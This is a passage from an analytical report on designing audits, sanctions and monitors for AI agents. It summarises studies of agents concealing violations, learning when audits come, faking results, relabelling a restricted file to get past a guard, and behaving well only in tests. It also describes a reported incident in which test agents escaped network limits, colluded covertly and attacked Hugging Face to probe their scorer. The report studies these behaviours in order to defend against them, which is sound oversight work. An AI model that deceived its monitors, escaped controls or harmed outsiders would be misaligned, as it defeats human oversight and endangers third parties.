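The small model had 52 successes with the persuasive prompt, down from 54 without it. The p-value was 0.62, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 62% of the time. The experiment found no effect of the wording, but it could have missed a moderate one because three of the four task families were already at 100% success, leaving only 15 tasks on which success could rise.

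The result also has little bearing on deterrence, because the study measured task success and the tasks offered no obvious gain from breaking a rule. Sajja and colleagues' warnings about lost contracts did reduce violations, so words may do more to stop a model from breaking a contract than to make it better at scheduling. In both studies, the models had no future work to lose.

The rise from 60% to 100% on scheduling tasks doesn't show that the system responds to future loss either, because the richer allocation also made it more capable. Su's abstract gives a p-value of 0.008 for this rise, but the detailed results give that value for overall success under the persuasive prompt.

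Su's evidence on repeated relationships comes from simulating 3,000 tasks 20 times under each scheme. Compared with a fixed prompt, the full scheme, with earned authority, audits, bonuses and a record of tenure, cut the share of false success claims from 33% to 11.5% and more than doubled the value produced per unit of resources. But removing the effect of tenure and future rewards lowered value per unit of resources by only 0.1% and left false claims at 11.5%. Removing the rule that matched resources to tasks lowered value per unit of resources by 79%.

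Su explains that the simulated bonuses and verification were strong enough to secure effort without future consequences, so the theorem's threshold was zero. This is reasonable, but it means the simulation didn't test the theorem in a case where effort depends on future consequences. The simulated agent's average effort was 0.56 under the full scheme and almost zero under the others, but this isn't good evidence either, because Su gave the agent an intrinsic motive only under the full scheme, and that motive alone would produce an effort of 0.3.

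### Posted stakes and reputation without a lasting identity

If an agent can return under a new name, the company can require something that the agent can't take with it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models agents that sell services under replaceable identities, with blockchain markets as the main application. For example, a proposed standard called ERC-8004 gives each agent a public identifier and a record of feedback, but doesn't establish which person or firm controls the agent.

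In the model, an agent's reputation consists of its average score and the depth of the record behind it, and both bring in more business. In each period the agent can serve its customers honestly for a fee, or it can steal part of what they entrust to it and start again with almost no reputation. A good reputation therefore gives the agent more future business to lose if it steals, but also more to steal now.

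When reputation changes slowly, which effect is stronger depends on whether the share of business the agent can steal, θ, exceeds the value of keeping one unit of business forever. That value is f/(1 − δ), where f is the fee per unit. If θ is larger, temptation grows with reputation. In the baseline of Gatta and colleagues, f is 0.06 and θ is 0.7. At δ = 0.95, keeping a unit is worth 1.2, so a better reputation makes theft less attractive. At δ = 0.9, it is worth only 0.6. Their formulas then imply that, in the limiting case where honest work no longer changes reputation, stealing is more profitable than honesty for an agent with more than about 45% of the maximum business, while a less trusted agent stays honest. In this case, a customer who relies on a long, clean record would choose the agent with the strongest incentive to steal.

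A stake that the agent forfeits after misconduct can reverse this. In the same limiting case, at δ = 0.9, a stake of about 7% of the business the agent handles is enough to keep every agent honest if locking it up costs 2% of the stake's value per period. This case favours honesty, though, because an agent that starts again never rebuilds its reputation. An agent that can rebuild quickly loses less by stealing. Stakes also make honest work more expensive, and when capital is costly they can make theft more tempting for some agents. Gatta and colleagues nevertheless prove that, within the limits they set on the cost of capital, a larger stake never makes theft worthwhile for an agent that would otherwise stay honest.

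If the agent can keep its old name with a lower score, part of its long record survives and continues to attract customers. Forcing it to start again under a new name destroys more of its future income and, in the numerical results, generally deters more agents.

In this model, an agent that steals always loses its stake and its reputation. Skipped checks are harder to catch, so if the provider can take a new name for free, the one-shot condition applies again and the software company needs the earlier deposit of 12 on top of the fee. A deposit works without a lasting identity, because the provider loses the money whatever name it uses next, but unlike dismissal, it requires proof of a violation.

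### Using an agent's lack of memory

An agent's memory loss can help a principal that tests the agent before deploying it. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study a principal that can't punish an AI or restrict its options, only decide whether to deploy it. The AI may be aligned and prefer the good action, or misaligned and prefer the bad one. If a misaligned AI knows when it's in a test, it behaves well until deployment and badly afterwards, so the principal learns nothing from the tests.

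Chen and colleagues suppose instead that the principal can make tests look like the real task and erase the AI's memory between them. This is easier with software than with people, because the principal can run identical copies or restore an earlier state. The AI understands the overall procedure but can't tell which stage it has reached, so it must behave well with the same probability at every stage.

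Suppose the principal deploys the AI only if it passes all N tests. A misaligned AI gains R by taking the bad action in deployment, loses 1 by taking the good action there, and gets 0 if the principal never deploys it. If it always behaves badly, it never reaches deployment. If it always behaves well, it reaches deployment but loses 1. Its best choice is to behave well with probability

N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

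The table gives the results for R = 4.

| Number of tests | Chance of good behaviour at each stage | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 73% | 4% |
| 20 | 76% | 0.4% |

With more tests, a misaligned AI behaves better at each stage but is less likely to pass them all. Chen and colleagues call the detection of misaligned AIs the screening effect. Under the disciplining effect, a misaligned AI that passes every test still behaves well some of the time because it can't be sure the tests are over.

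The principal may prefer to rely on discipline if good behaviour is valuable enough. With R = 4, it can promise to deploy any AI that behaves well in slightly less than 80% of a long series of tests. A misaligned AI then behaves well almost 80% of the time in deployment too. If a good action is worth 1 to the principal and a bad one is worth −1, deploying even a misaligned AI is worth about 0.6 per action.

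That promise works only if the principal can commit to it. If deploying a misaligned AI were clearly profitable, a principal without commitment would deploy it whatever the tests showed, and the AI would have no reason to behave well. Screening still works without commitment as long as the AI doesn't remember earlier stages. If it does remember them, the principal can keep it uncertain about whether it's being tested by randomising the number of tests, but this helps only a principal that can commit. Without commitment, an AI that reaches the stage after the longest possible series of tests knows that it's in deployment, and the scheme fails by backward induction from that stage.

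The AI may also notice clues about whether a task is real. Chen and colleagues prove that a long enough series of tests still screens out misaligned AIs if every clue appears in tests with at least some minimum probability. If one clue appears only in deployment, a misaligned AI can behave perfectly until it sees that clue.

The software company can audit the agent by giving it realistic test tasks and recording every command, which catches every skipped check. If one task in four is a test and the agent can't tell which, the detection probability is 0.25. With a sanction of 8, that satisfies the one-shot condition even for an agent with no future work to lose. The company can erase the agent's memory after each task and still penalise the provider as well, because it can keep its own record of flags. The theorem doesn't address Kolt's objection, though, because the misaligned AI in the model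 has goals and chooses the best way to achieve them.

### An experiment on the cost of compliance

In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) tested whether language models break rules more often when compliance has a lower payoff. A planning agent at one organisation held a restricted file. It could give the task to an internal specialist or to one at another organisation, but sending the file outside required approval or, in some cases, authorised removal of sensitive content. The payoff from using the outside specialist was always 10, while the payoff from using the internal one fell from 10 to 8, 5 and 2 over four levels of pressure.

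Without a governing rule, violations rose from 0% at the first level to 20.8% at the last. The published totals and trend imply rates of 12.5% and 14.6% at the two levels in between. Asking for approval always had a payoff of 9, so a violation gave the agent no more than the best permitted route at the first level and only 1 more at the others. The largest jump, from 0% to 12.5%, came when that gain first appeared. The later increase is harder to explain as payoff maximisation, because the best permitted route hadn't become worse. The models apparently reacted to the falling payoff of the internal route, even though asking for approval was still a better option.

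The agents in this condition had no delegation rule in their instructions, so their choices don't show a willingness to break a known rule. Adding a short statement of the rule reduced violations to 7.0% overall, but the violation rate still rose by an estimated 4.3 percentage points per level of pressure, compared with 6.5 without the rule. Present payoffs seem to affect some models' conduct even when they know the rule.

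Abdullah X compared six conditions, each with 384 episodes and the same four models.

| Condition | What it added | Violations | Completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No institution | Nothing | 12.0% | 86.5% |
| Concise prompt | A brief rule | 7.0% | 90.9% |
| Constitutional prompt | A detailed rule, including that relabelling a file doesn't lift its restrictions | 0% | 95.1% |
| Provenance prompt | A detailed rule and the file's original permission | 1.8% | 93.5% |
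| Local guard | A program that checks the file's current label | 5.7% | 93.2% |
| Provenance guard | A program that checks the original permission and any authorised change to it | 0% | 95.6% |

The local guard failed only in scenarios where an ordinary edit could make a restricted file look unrestricted. DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of the 22 violations in those scenarios. In one case, without being told to look for a loophole, it recognised that the policy blocked the outside route, relabelled the file and then sent it.

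Only two conditions, the constitutional prompt and the provenance guard, had no violations. Under the prompt, the agents never attempted a forbidden transfer. The guard blocked attempts in 51 episodes, and in 44 of these the agent then finished the task by a permitted route. Such a guard answers Kolt's objection most directly, since it works whether the agent is badly motivated, mistaken or indifferent. However, it can block only actions that a program can recognise as forbidden. The prompt was not limited in this way, but its success depended on the models following it.

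Zero violations in 384 episodes is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1%. The models were much weaker than the strongest ones available at the time, and more capable agents might follow rules more reliably or find more loopholes. None of the six conditions made an agent's future work depend on its current behavior.

### Measuring the response to a future loss

A company could test for that response directly by giving the same agent the same tasks, tools and computing budget in two groups of runs. In one group, a flag would end a contract with ten more tasks still to come. In the other, the current task would be the last whether or not it was flagged. If the agent skipped the checks equally often in both groups, its effective δ would be close to zero. The company would need about 200 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of skipped checks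 from 20% to 10%.

Within a single run, however, a model cannot tell a true announcement from an empty threat, so the comparison measures how the model reacts to being told about a future loss. To test whether the loss itself matters, the company could let agents remember earlier tasks, make the same announcement to every agent and carry out the penalties in only one group. If the penalties matter, the two groups should behave more and more differently over time.

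The company should test the provider's response separately, because it may appear only when the provider releases a new version. The company could threaten some providers with dismissal and not others, and compare how much the two groups' skipping rates change from one version to the next. If neither the agents nor the providers respond, the company should set L to zero and then either audit half of all tasks, collect a larger deposit or block the deviation.

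## Testing the scheme against concealment and adaptation

An agent that responds to penalties can avoid them by following the rules or by hiding its violations. The calculations so far have used a fixed detection power for each inspection. If the agent can lower that detection power, a scheme that passes every earlier test may still fail.

### When more auditing catches fewer violations

In the running example, the agent gains 11 by skipping the long security review. A flag costs it 44 (the fee of 8 and future work worth 36), and an audit detects the violation half the time, so auditing half of such tasks was enough to deter it. But suppose the agent can spend 2 on concealment, which lowers the detection power from 0.5 to 0.1. At an audit rate of a, skipping the review is worth

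- 11 − 0.5a × 44 = 11 − 22a if the agent conceals nothing, and
- 11 − 2 − 0.1a × 44 = 9 − 4.4a if it conceals the violation.

Concealment pays once a exceeds 2/17.6, or about 11%.

| Audit rate | Value of an open violation | Value of a concealed violation | Share of violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.8 | 8.6 | 5% |
| 20% | 6.6 | 8.1 | 2% |
| 50% | 0 | 6.8 | 5% |
| 100% | −11 | 4.6 | 10% |

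Doubling the audit rate from 10% to 20% lowers the catch rate from 5% to 2%, and the company has to audit half of these tasks to get back to 5%. No audit rate deters the agent, because a concealed violation is worth 4.6 even if the company audits everything.

The company would see its flags drop by more than half, but that alone wouldn't show whether the audits had deterred violations or led the agent to conceal them. To find out, the company needs a separate measure of how often the agent commits violations. It could use realistic test tasks, like those that Chen and colleagues study, and keep a complete record where the agent can't reach it. Violations on the test tasks would also fall under deterrence but not under concealment.

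Ordinary tasks are safer, because an agent that gains 2 by skipping the checks and loses 2 by hiding it is no better off. This protection disappears if the agent can devise one method of concealment and reuse it on hundreds of tasks.

Abrupt changes like the one at 11% can occur with other numbers too. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) studies people who can fake some of the features used to make a decision about them. The risk of an audit determines which features they fake, but not how much they fake each one. A company that gradually raises its audit rate may therefore see no change for a while and then a sudden switch to another kind of violation. The result assumes that larger fakes are no easier to detect than small ones. If they are, people can do better by faking several features a little.

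*Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* found that monitors did substantially worse against agents that knew they were being monitored, and that giving the monitor more information helped less than expected. A company that measures detection power on agents that don't know about its audits will therefore overestimate how much those audits will catch once it announces them.

### Three conditions for deterrence with rare audits

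Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, build on a line of enforcement models, going back to Malik's in 1990, in which offenders pay to avoid detection. They add a provider that writes the AI agent's training objective and commits to a random choice of evaluator. Agents come in different types, with different gains from misconduct. Rare audits deter every type if three conditions hold:

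1. The evidence of a violation survives concealment.
2. The agent can't learn before it acts whether an audit will follow.
3. The provider can scale up the sanction, instead of only withholding the reward for the task.

In their analysis, each type of violation has a deterrence threshold, which is the net gain divided by the detection power that remains after concealment. In the example, the threshold is 11/0.5 = 22 for an open violation and 9/0.1 = 90 for a concealed one. The audit rate must be at least the highest threshold divided by the total loss after a flag.

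| Total loss after a flag | Audit rate that deters open violations | Audit rate that deters concealed violations | If concealment removes all evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 50% | impossible | impossible |
| 440 | 5% | 20% | impossible |
| 4,400 | 0.5% | 2% | impossible |

A larger sanction works in the third column because concealment leaves some evidence to find. In the last column, concealment reduces the agent's gain from 11 to 9 but removes the risk of a sanction, so the sanction's size is irrelevant. The company then has to create evidence that the agent can't erase, reduce the gain from skipping the review to below 2, or make concealment reduce the agent's gain by more than 11.

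The company could also remove ways to conceal violations. Suppose a second concealment method costs 4 and lowers the detection power to 0.02. Its threshold is 7/0.02 = 350, so at a loss of 440 the company would have to audit 80% of these tasks instead of 20%. One poorly recorded part of a system can therefore determine how much auditing the whole system needs.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades evidence by the strongest adversary it can withstand. An agent's own account gets the lowest grade. Logs that the provider controls withstand tampering by the agent but not by the provider. Records that outside witnesses have confirmed also withstand later tampering by the provider. Records from a computing environment that can prove which program it ran withstand fabrication when they are first made. Even such records are evidence only about the work they cover,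 so a perfect log of the test server would not show a command the agent ran elsewhere.

### Whether the sanction can really be scaled

The third condition revives Becker's argument for rare inspections and heavy penalties. A person's wealth limits the penalty, and an employer must compensate workers for bearing risk. Gans and Holden argue that a provider can avoid both constraints because it writes the agent's objective. The company in the running example only rents its agent, so it would have to either require a deposit of 396 to raise the loss from 44 to 440 or persuade the provider to change the agent's training.

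The earlier problems of rare penalties and bounded rewards also affect training. With a loss of 4,400 and a 2% audit rate, the company would flag a concealed violation only about once in 500 attempts, but Gans and Holden assume the agent perceives such odds correctly.

A larger sanction also makes concealment attractive at lower audit rates. With a loss of 440, an undeterred agent will conceal its violations at any audit rate above about 1.1%. Gans and Holden show that stronger auditing makes concealment more attractive to violators in general, and that the harm violators do to third parties can rise as a result.

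They also warn that a nominal sanction may not change how an agent ranks its actions. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents in which one agent, whose profile told it to create conflict, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and carried on. In its written reasoning, the agent treated being reported as more conflict, not as a punishment. Across the study, the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Making such a penalty ten times larger would probably change nothing, because avoiding it was not part of the agent's goal.

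### Keeping the audit draw secret

An agent that knows when an audit is coming doesn't need to conceal anything. It can comply on audited tasks and violate on the rest. If finding out costs it c, this plan is worth (1 − a)g − c, so deterring it requires

a ≥ 1 − c/g

With a gain of 11 and a cost of 2, the company would have to audit 82% of these tasks. The sanction doesn't appear in the formula because the agent never incurs it. Gans and Holden prove more generally that the audit rate has a floor that a larger sanction can't lower. A leak therefore most weakens the rare, severe audits that looked cheap in the last table.

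The remedy is to choose which tasks to audit only after the agent's action is final. Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026) show in *Blindfold* that this choice can't leak before the action. They mainly study how to use audits to estimate how often an agent commits violations, and they prove that auditing more tasks can't fix the estimate if the agent can exploit a leak. In a constructed example with 500 episodes and an audit rate of 20%, an agent that knew which episodes would be audited attempted a violation in 79% of episodes, and the audits found none. They did not establish that real language models look for such leaks on their own. The model they tested avoided violations in audited episodes when text planted in its input told it what notice to look for.

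If the company waits until the agent has acted to draw which cases to audit, the audit comes too late to undo a deletion or recall a message. For actions like these, the company can check every case beforehand, so there is no draw for the agent to find out about.

A provider can also randomise how it scores the work. Suppose two evaluators are equally likely, and honest work scores 5 with either. A cheating solution scores 10 with the lenient evaluator and 2 with the stricter one, which recognises the cheat. Cheating averages 6, so an agent that cares only about its average score cheats, but one that sufficiently dislikes variation in its score prefers the certain 5. Gans and Holden treat this risk aversion as something the provider can choose in training, but it deters cheating only if the cheat scores below honest work with the stricter evaluator, after subtracting the effort of concealment.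 If effort worth 0.5 points raises the 2 to a 6, cheating nets 5.5 even with the stricter evaluator, and no degree of risk aversion deters it.

### Credit for stopping

Some tasks have no permitted solution. For example, the company might ask for a fix that requires changing a file the agent may not touch. If the agent stops and reports this, it earns nothing. If faking a result costs the agent nothing, the company flags 10% of fakes, and the only penalty is losing the fee of 8, then faking earns the agent 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 on average. Under that penalty, faking can't be worse than stopping, because an agent that stops doesn't earn the fee either. Gans and Holden prove that faking is strictly better unless detection is certain.

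The threat of dismissal reduces the value of faking to 7.2 − 0.1 × 36 = 3.6, so a credit slightly above 3.6 would be enough to make the agent stop instead. But the credit must also stay below 4, the amount the agent earns for doing a solvable task properly, or the agent will stop on solvable tasks as well. The solver that Agarwal and colleagues rewarded for abstaining had also abstained on solvable tasks.

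If the agent can hide a faked result completely and at no loss to itself, faking is worth the full 8 and the necessary credit is twice what honest work earns, so the range disappears. The company could then give the credit only after a person or another model has confirmed that the task can't be done, so that a high credit wouldn't tempt the agent to abandon solvable tasks. Screening out impossible tasks before assigning them would also help.

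Once the agent has broken a rule, the company wants it to admit the violation. The lower penalty for admissions suggested earlier worked when the gain was 2. With a gain of 11, the penalty for admitting must be at least 11, or the agent will violate and confess. But if half the tasks are audited, the agent's expected loss from hiding the violation is only 2 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 44 = 4.2, so it won't admit anything if the penalty is higher than that. No single penalty can both deter the violation and get the agent to admit it. If the agent could lose 440 by carrying on in secret, its expected loss from hiding would be 24, and any penalty for admissions between 11 and 24 would work. Gans and Holden reach the same conclusion, provided that the agent loses enough by continuing without leaving evidence.

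### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities, some of the agents escaped their network restrictions and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien, describes this as the first publicly confirmed case of AI models carrying out a whole attack on an outside organisation by themselves.

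OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and worked together on ways to cheat the test. About 700 joined the attack.

By then many agents had already obtained the answers to their tasks by unauthorised means, and they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not implemented the check, so the agents gained nothing by preparing for it. Graber (2026), in *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety*, points out that it was reasonable to expect the check, because the benchmark's published description includes one.

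Gans and Holden apply their conditions to the incident as follows:

- **The sanction was too small.** The agents expected disqualification, which could cost them at most the credit for the task. Those that believed they had already been disqualified had nothing further to lose.
- **The grader was fixed in advance.** This made it worthwhile to learn about it before submitting an answer.
- **Stopping earned nothing.** Many agents had tasks they could not solve. Graber reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.
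- **The evidence mostly survived.** The record of the main violation withstood the attempts to alter it that investigators observed. METR found alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all of them small.

On this account, better logging alone would not have prevented the attack. The agents attacked a third party because they thought someone would check their work, which is an extreme case of how an expected audit can lead to concealment that harms outsiders.

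Graber models this effect with agents that attack only if they believe that the scorer checks where an answer came from, that they can reach the record the scorer will use, and that they are unlikely to be caught. If h is the perceived hazard of attacking and r measures how far the agents can alter the record, an agent attacks only if its confidence that a check exists exceeds h/(h + r). With h = 1 and r = 3, this threshold is 25%. If the agents can't alter the record at all, r is zero and the threshold is 100%, so even an agent that is certain of the check has no reason to attack. Protecting the record therefore works even when nothing else is known about the agents, but making them fear a check is dangerous if they can reach the record.

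Both explanations give the agents the same main motive, and the evidence for it is fairly strong. Graber cites the investigators' finding that 97 of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour were seeking access to the scorer or information about it. The proposed remedies have less support, because nobody has rerun the evaluation with larger penalties or credit for stopping. Graber's model also leaves out the handful of agents that made the discoveries and describes only the several hundred that responded to them.

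Neither model covers what happened to the warnings inside OpenAI. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, recounts that security staff found an agents' message board weeks before the breach and advised that the evaluation need not stop. The leaders of a later response didn't know about the board. They fixed the vulnerability they had found, the evaluations resumed, and the agents set up a board again. Singh argues that more reviewers won't solve this unless their findings reach someone with the authority to stop the work. In the compliance condition, a flag counts towards p only if somebody acts on it. If staff act on only half of all flags, the company has to audit twice as much to keep p the same.

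### Violations that come back in a new form

Besides concealing a violation, an agent can wait until the company catches one version and then switch to another. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) studies this kind of switching in a dynamic inspection game between a regulator and a firm. The regulator commits to a detection technology. The firm decides whether to do something harmful and, after a sanction, whether to pay for a redesign that the regulator must detect again.

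When sanctions are bounded, the game has three Markov perfect equilibria, in which each side's choices depend only on the current situation. In the first, the firm complies fully. In the second, it does harm until the regulator recognises the conduct. In the third, it keeps redesigning.

A simplified example shows where each outcome comes from. Suppose the firm gains 2 per period from the harmful conduct, pays 8 when the regulator detects it and pays 12 for a redesign. If the regulator detects a version with probability m per period, that version lasts 1/m periods and earns 2/m on average. The first version is worth launching if 2/m exceeds the penalty of 8, so m must be below 25%. Another version is worth designing if 2/m exceeds the penalty plus the redesign cost, 8 + 12 = 20, so m must be below 10%.

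| Detection probability per period | What the firm does | Harmful periods out of 100 | Detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Keeps redesigning | 100 | 5 |
| 9% | Keeps redesigning | 100 | 9 |
| 11% | Stops after the first detection | about 9 | about 1 |
| 30% | Complies | 0 | 0 |

Raising detection from 5% to 9% nearly doubles the regulator's cases but prevents no harm. A further rise to 11% removes most of the harm. Jin and colleagues find a threshold of this kind for investment in AI monitoring. Below it, more monitoring can add to the workload without reducing total harm. The threshold rises if the firm also uses AI to make redesigns cheaper. In the simplified version, cutting the redesign cost from 12 to 2 would raise the threshold from 10% to 20%, and a regulator with 11% detection would again be pursuing redesigned versions.

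*Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* develops the legal side of this argument. It distinguishes detecting conduct from recognising it as a known kind of harm in a new form. If a regulator is slow to learn new patterns, the firm has time to profit from each one. For the software company, a rule that looks for one form of false test report will miss the next, while a check that the tests actually ran covers every form.

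### When people must review the flags

Human review can become the bottleneck. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that agents produce intermediate steps and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them. Jin and colleagues find that when people with little time must review what an AI system flags, the false-positive rate matters as much as the intensity of detection.

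This example uses the earlier 1,000 sessions, 20 of which contain a violation, and assumes that reviewers have time to check only 30 flags, chosen at random. The first row uses the same auditor as before, and the other two rows are hypothetical.

| Auditor | Flags | Violations that reviewers confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 87%, flags 5% of compliant sessions | 66 | 8 |
| Catches 100%, flags 5% of compliant sessions | 69 | 9 |
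| Catches 70%, flags 1% of compliant sessions | 24 | 14 |

Catching every violation adds only one confirmed case. The auditor that misses the most violations leads to the most confirmed cases, because reviewers can check everything it flags.

Congestion can also get worse by itself. If violations rose from 2% to 10% of sessions, the first auditor would raise about 132 flags, and the share of violations that reviewers confirm would fall from 39% to 20%. The expected penalty would therefore fall as violations became more common.

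*Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* reports that having people review only cases that had already been flagged improved the detection rate by 15% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The company could also review the flags with the strongest evidence first, instead of choosing them at random.

### What carries over from firms to AI agents

Jin and colleagues model a firm that weighs profits against penalties over many periods. An AI provider fits that description better than an AI model does. A provider that saves money by skipping checks could have its agent skip them in a different way each time a customer objects.

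An agent that remembers nothing after each task can't change its conduct in response to a sanction, but training can change it without any plan on the agent's part. If the auditor penalises only the violations it recognises, training favours the ones it misses. Agents that share information can adapt without further training. In the July incident, a few agents made discoveries that hundreds of others then used, so the effort per agent was small. Even that effort may not burden the agents, since, as Gans and Holden note, concealment can use the provider's resources.

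Principals who delegate to AI agents also have some advantages over a regulator. A company that recognises a new violation can block it in every copy of the agent at once and search its logs for earlier cases. A developer can retrain the model, and may be able to impose penalties larger than any fine a firm could pay. The investment threshold is therefore still a reason to avoid half-measures, but its level has to be measured on the agents concerned.

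### A checklist for concealment and adaptation

| Symptom | Condition that has probably failed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Flags fall after audits increase, but violations on fully recorded test tasks don't | Evidence survives concealment | Keep records out of the agent's reach, close poorly recorded routes, make concealment costlier |
| Audited tasks are clean, but later checks find violations on unaudited ones | The agent can't learn the draw | Draw audits after the action is final; check irreversible actions every time |
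| Penalised agents repeat the violation at the same rate | The sanction is large enough and affects the agent's choices | Raise the deposit or change the training objective; block the action if neither works |
| Agents fake results on tasks they can't do | Stopping pays at least as much as faking | Give credit for confirmed impossibility; screen out impossible tasks |
| Agents that expect disqualification take greater risks | The agent still has something to lose | Add a separate penalty for continuing and a smaller one for admitting |
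| New versions of a violation keep appearing, and cases rise while harm doesn't fall | Monitoring is above the investment threshold | Test for the underlying conduct, make redesign costlier, or expand monitoring enough to cross the threshold |
| Unreviewed flags pile up, and most of those reviewed are false | Review capacity matches the number of flags | Reduce false alarms and rank flags before people see them |
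| Staff notice warnings, but the work continues | Somebody acts on the flags | Send findings to a person who can stop the work and must approve a restart |
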